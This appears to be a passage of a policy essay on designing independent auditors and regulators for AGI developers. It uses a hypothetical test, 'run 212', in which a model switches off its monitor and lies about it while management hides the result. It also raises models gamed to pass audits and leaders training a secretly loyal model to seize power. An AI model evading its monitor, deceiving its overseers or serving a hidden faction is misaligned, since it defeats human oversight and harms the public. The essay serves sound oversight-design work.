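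The developer could ask a judge to stop a trust's auditor from publishing confidential information. The developer would have a weaker case if the contract expressly let the auditor send its full findings to regulators without the developer's permission.

#### Acting on the report

Under every design, the developer's own directors should receive the report. Management misled them about run 212, and they can dismiss those responsible or order management to stop using the model. They may decline to act, though, if the model is making the company a lot of money.

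GAO could then only report to Congress, which could hold hearings or pass a law. A new auditor would be in the same position unless a regulator was ready to use its findings. Trustees could do little more than complain unless the charter also let them replace directors.

The joint project offers the most direct remedy. Forethought proposes fitting the project's data centres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use, mainly to prevent the United States from taking over the project after it had built AGI. A government that read about run 212 could apparently use the same switches to shut the model down. Shutting it down would be a drastic response to one bad test, and governments might hesitate to do so except in an emergency.

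### A protected auditor paired with a regulator

Under *Bowsher* and *Slaughter*, Congress must choose between giving officials secure tenure and giving them the power to issue orders, even if their terms are long. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* proposes a seven-member AI safety commission with fourteen-year terms and its own funding, which would certify advanced models and enforce safety standards. Because the commission could enforce standards against companies, a President could probably dismiss its members as early as their first year.

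Congress could create both an auditor and a regulator. The auditor would have secure tenure, investigate the developer and report to Congress. The regulator would decide whether to order the developer to stop, and would have no power over the auditor's job or money.

The American nuclear weapons programme already has something similar in the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations but does not have to accept them. No more than three of the board's five members may belong to one party.

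#### When the regulator is willing to act

The FRONTIER Act already contains most of what the regulator would need. If a verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Under the pairing, the protected auditor, rather than a private verifier, would make the referral.

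If the auditor concluded on a Monday that run 212 revealed such a risk, the Secretary would have the referral by Thursday and could issue a provisional order on Friday, without hearing the developer first if the danger was too urgent to wait. That order could last 45 days, and a final order could then replace it for 90 days at a time. Breaking either order could cost the company up to $10 million a day, and an executive who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

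This is far quicker than anything GAO can do against the executive. But the Secretary has emergency power only over imminent catastrophes, and one run in which a model switched off its monitor might be serious but not urgent enough to qualify.

#### When the regulator does nothing

The pairing works less well if the President is an ally of the developer's chief executive. The Secretary could ignore the referral, and the FRONTIER Act does not require an explanation. Under the Act, the Secretary must tell Congress about orders issued, but not about referrals that led to no order.

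Congress could fill this gap by using the rule it already applies to the Energy Department. The Secretary would have to answer every referral within, say, ten days, and send Congress signed, written reasons for doing nothing. The Secretary could still give bad reasons. This duty would probably survive a court challenge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules Congress sets for agencies' work.

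State attorneys general, who work for their states and not for the President, are another safeguard. Under the bill, those who opt in receive the verifiers' reports and referrals and may sue a developer that breaks the verification rules. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written in the Washington Examiner by a supporter of licensed verifiers, goes further and envisions attorneys general asking courts to block a release.

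Congress could not solve the problem by having the auditor's finding automatically stop the model, because the auditor would then be executing the law, as the Comptroller General was in *Bowsher*.

A waiting period would be safer. Congress could require developers to wait 30 days after every audit report before releasing a model, whatever the report concluded. This would give the regulator time to act without giving the auditor power to give orders. But its effect would depend on what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) interprets OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules as giving evaluators no power to block a release and letting a developer go ahead once a deadline has passed. That would reward a developer whenever the regulator is slow or friendly.

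A rule about releases also wouldn't help with run 212, because the developer never planned to release that model. Any waiting period would have to apply before the developer started using a new model internally.

#### When the regulator is too eager

A President might also use safety as an excuse to punish a company. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* criticises the administration for using its export control powers in 2026 as an opaque "kill switch" on AI models, and warns that the administration could bypass a new law in the same way. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still get around this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

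A protected auditor would help here too, because a court can overturn an arbitrary final order, and a public report that found no serious danger would make the order harder for the government to defend. The provisional order is more worrying, since the developer can't ordinarily challenge it in court until a final order replaces it. A company could therefore lose the use of its best model for up to 45 days on weak evidence.

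#### Protecting private verifiers

Congress could get some of the same benefits more cheaply by improving the position of the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers. The bill already gives them one good reason to be honest, because a verifier must lose its licence if a model it approved proves unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The threat of lawsuits is a much weaker incentive, since the bill makes verifiers immune from suits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct.

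The verifiers lack protection from the developers that hire them. Congress could give each verifier a single fixed-length contract that the developer could end only on listed grounds, and require a dismissed verifier to send its unfinished findings to Commerce and to Congress. Letting Commerce veto dismissals would be simpler, but it would make verifiers dependent on an official who answers to the President. The bill gives GAO a useful supporting role by having it report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

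### Arguments for and against carrying the model over

The main argument for an outside body is that it would relieve a pressure AI evaluators already face. METR's reliance on Anthropic's invitation is one example, and Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem among evaluators generally. A legal right of access would remove this problem. The Gujarat experiment also gives some support to no longer letting companies choose and pay their own auditors.

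The arguments against tying the auditor to an outside body are mostly about how companies differ from government departments and how AI differs from what state auditors usually examine.

#### A company is not a department

Congress can cut a department's budget, change its duties or abolish it. A trust has none of these powers over a company funded by customers and investors, so the company's managers might read a critical report and change nothing.

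This objection is serious if the trust only appoints the auditor, and weaker if the trust can also replace directors. A trust with both powers would have more direct power over a company's managers than Congress has over cabinet members, whom it can remove only by impeachment. But OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if staff and investors refuse to accept the dismissal.

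Customers and insurers could also put pressure on the company. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, and to press developers to carry insurance that expressly covers AI risks. A developer that fell out with its auditor might then lose contracts or insurance. This pressure would be strongest on companies that need government business and weakest on a dominant developer whose customers had no alternative.

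#### Shareholders can amend a charter

The people a charter restrains can often change it. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. It had reason to allow this, since the arrangement was new and might have needed correcting. But an auditor who relied on such a trust would still have to consider what the largest shareholders thought.

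Legislatures can repeal statutes too, but they have to do it in public and usually over an opposition's protests. A charter could create some of the same obstacles by requiring a year's public notice of any change and keeping the sitting auditor under the old rules until the term ends. Shareholders could still weaken the office eventually, but not in time to stop a report that was already written.

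Management might also move the model to a new company that the charter did not bind. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act guard against this by also applying to a developer's affiliates and successors and, unless the order provides otherwise, to later models trained largely on the suspended one. A contract with a trust could define the companies and models it covers in similar terms, but it would bind only those who signed it or took over its obligations.

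#### AI changes faster than auditors do

According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. A yearly audit would often be out of date. They suggest attaching conditions to each conclusion, so that it lapses when the conditions stop being true. Auditors would periodically study matters that change slowly, such as governance, review major changes as they happened, and monitor the rest automatically.

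That answers the objection about audit cycles but not the one about terms. Someone who understands AI well in 2026 may no longer do so by 2041. A single five-year term looks more sensible than GAO's fifteen-year one, and it would reduce independence only a little as long as the auditor remained hard to dismiss. The shorter term would make a strict ban on later jobs with developers even more important.

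Long vacancies would be more dangerous than at GAO, because an AGI developer might replace its models several times during a two-year gap. The law should require a deputy to be named in advance, who would have the full powers of the office during a vacancy.

#### Auditors need the developer's people and tools

Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff. An auditor would have to recruit from the developers, and its staff might hope to return to them for much higher pay.

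Cooling-off periods in both directions would help, but they would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Higher salaries may do more, and a levy could fund them if the statute exempted the auditor from government pay scales.

Dependence on the developer's AI could be harder to avoid. Auditors who have to read millions of test logs will probably use AI to do it, and the best model available may be the one under audit or one closely related to it. If that model can switch off a monitor and lie about it, auditors should not rely on it to summarise the logs. They could use a rival's model or an older one that they had tested thoroughly, although a rival's model might be much weaker if the audited developer was far ahead.

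The developer could also train its model to do well on the auditor's tests. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at or train on private test material without the auditor's consent, and they suggest planting marked data in the tests so that auditors can detect a breach later. They concede that their two highest levels of assurance, including the one designed to withstand deception by the developer, are not yet feasible, so for now even a fully independent auditor could fail to find run 212.

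#### Secrecy

Some findings would be dangerous to publish. An exact account of how a model evaded its monitor could help someone repeat the evasion, and a report on weak security could help thieves. Management could exploit this by claiming that any embarrassing finding is too dangerous to publish.

The usual answer is to write several versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions. In the hidden-test case, the public version could include the fact that management had withheld a serious safety result from its board, but leave out how the model did what it did. That fact would not help an attacker, and it is probably what management would most want to remove.

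Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer makes the redactions, and the under secretary can review any that the federal or state attorneys general think excessive. It would be better to let the auditor decide what to redact and make the developer appeal, because delay would no longer favour the developer.

#### When the government runs the project

If the government builds AGI itself, the outside body may not be separate from the developer. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a single American project under direct government control and proposes a civilian board of technical experts to oversee it. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid the training of larger models and certain uses of existing ones. Technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before moving to the next stage, including internal use.

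That proposal dates from September 2025, nine months before *Slaughter*. A board that makes binding decisions about a government project appears to exercise executive power, so the President could probably now dismiss its members at will. The President would then control both the project and the board that was supposed to restrain it. An advisory board would have a better claim to protection from dismissal, but the project's leaders could ignore its advice.

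Hastings-Woodhouse also wants specialist internal auditors, a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe, and a right for technical staff to halt a training run immediately. The right to halt a run seems the most robust of these because a halt takes effect before anyone senior can object, though it lasts only until senior officials overrule it.

Legislative audit fits a state-run AGI project better than a private company, because the project would be part of the executive and spend public money, like the bodies these offices usually audit. Secrecy would be the main obstacle. Congress could reduce this obstacle by keeping the project out of the intelligence agencies and writing GAO's access into the law that created the project.

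Under Forethought's rules, an international project would make the President only slightly less dominant. With 52% of the votes, the United States would decide every ordinary matter, probably including the auditor's budget. Forethought accepts this because the United States might otherwise refuse to join. If the smaller members could insist on only one exception, control of the auditor's appointment and budget would be a good choice, since the United States would keep all its control over the technology.

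#### Auditing the people in charge

An auditor might also have to investigate the leaders of a dominant AGI project. Those leaders could order staff to train a model that secretly obeyed them, then use it to take power in the company or the country. The auditor could not expect to find a written order, so it would have to test the model for hidden loyalties, which current methods can't reliably rule out.

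The auditor's independence matters more in an internal power grab than it did for run 212, because the suspect may be the person who would normally receive the report. Hastings-Woodhouse lists internal power grabs among the emergencies that a government project should plan for, but assigns the planning to a division of that project. That division would have difficulty acting if its own superiors were responsible. The auditor would need a standing right to report to people outside the project, such as leaders of both parties in Congress, without permission from anyone inside it.

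#### Capture of the outside body

An AGI developer may be richer than any company legislatures have dealt with. It could fund election campaigns, hire former officials and offer trustees well-paid work. It might also win over an outside body honestly, by persuading its members that the country will lose a race if the auditor slows development. A captured outside body would be worse than none, because its auditor would look independent without being so.

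Brundage and colleagues suggest that a body overseeing auditors should have diverse funding sources and be acceptable in more than one country, so that no single government can capture it. The auditor's protections could be spread out in the same way. One body could appoint the auditor with the opposition's consent, a levy could provide the funding, and the reports could go to several recipients. A developer would then have to capture several institutions instead of one.

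Dividing the powers this way makes it harder to control the auditor, even when there is good reason to. If the auditor were lazy or corrupt, several institutions would have to agree before anyone could act, and each might wait for another to move first. A supervisory board like the NAO's could at least deal with lesser failings.
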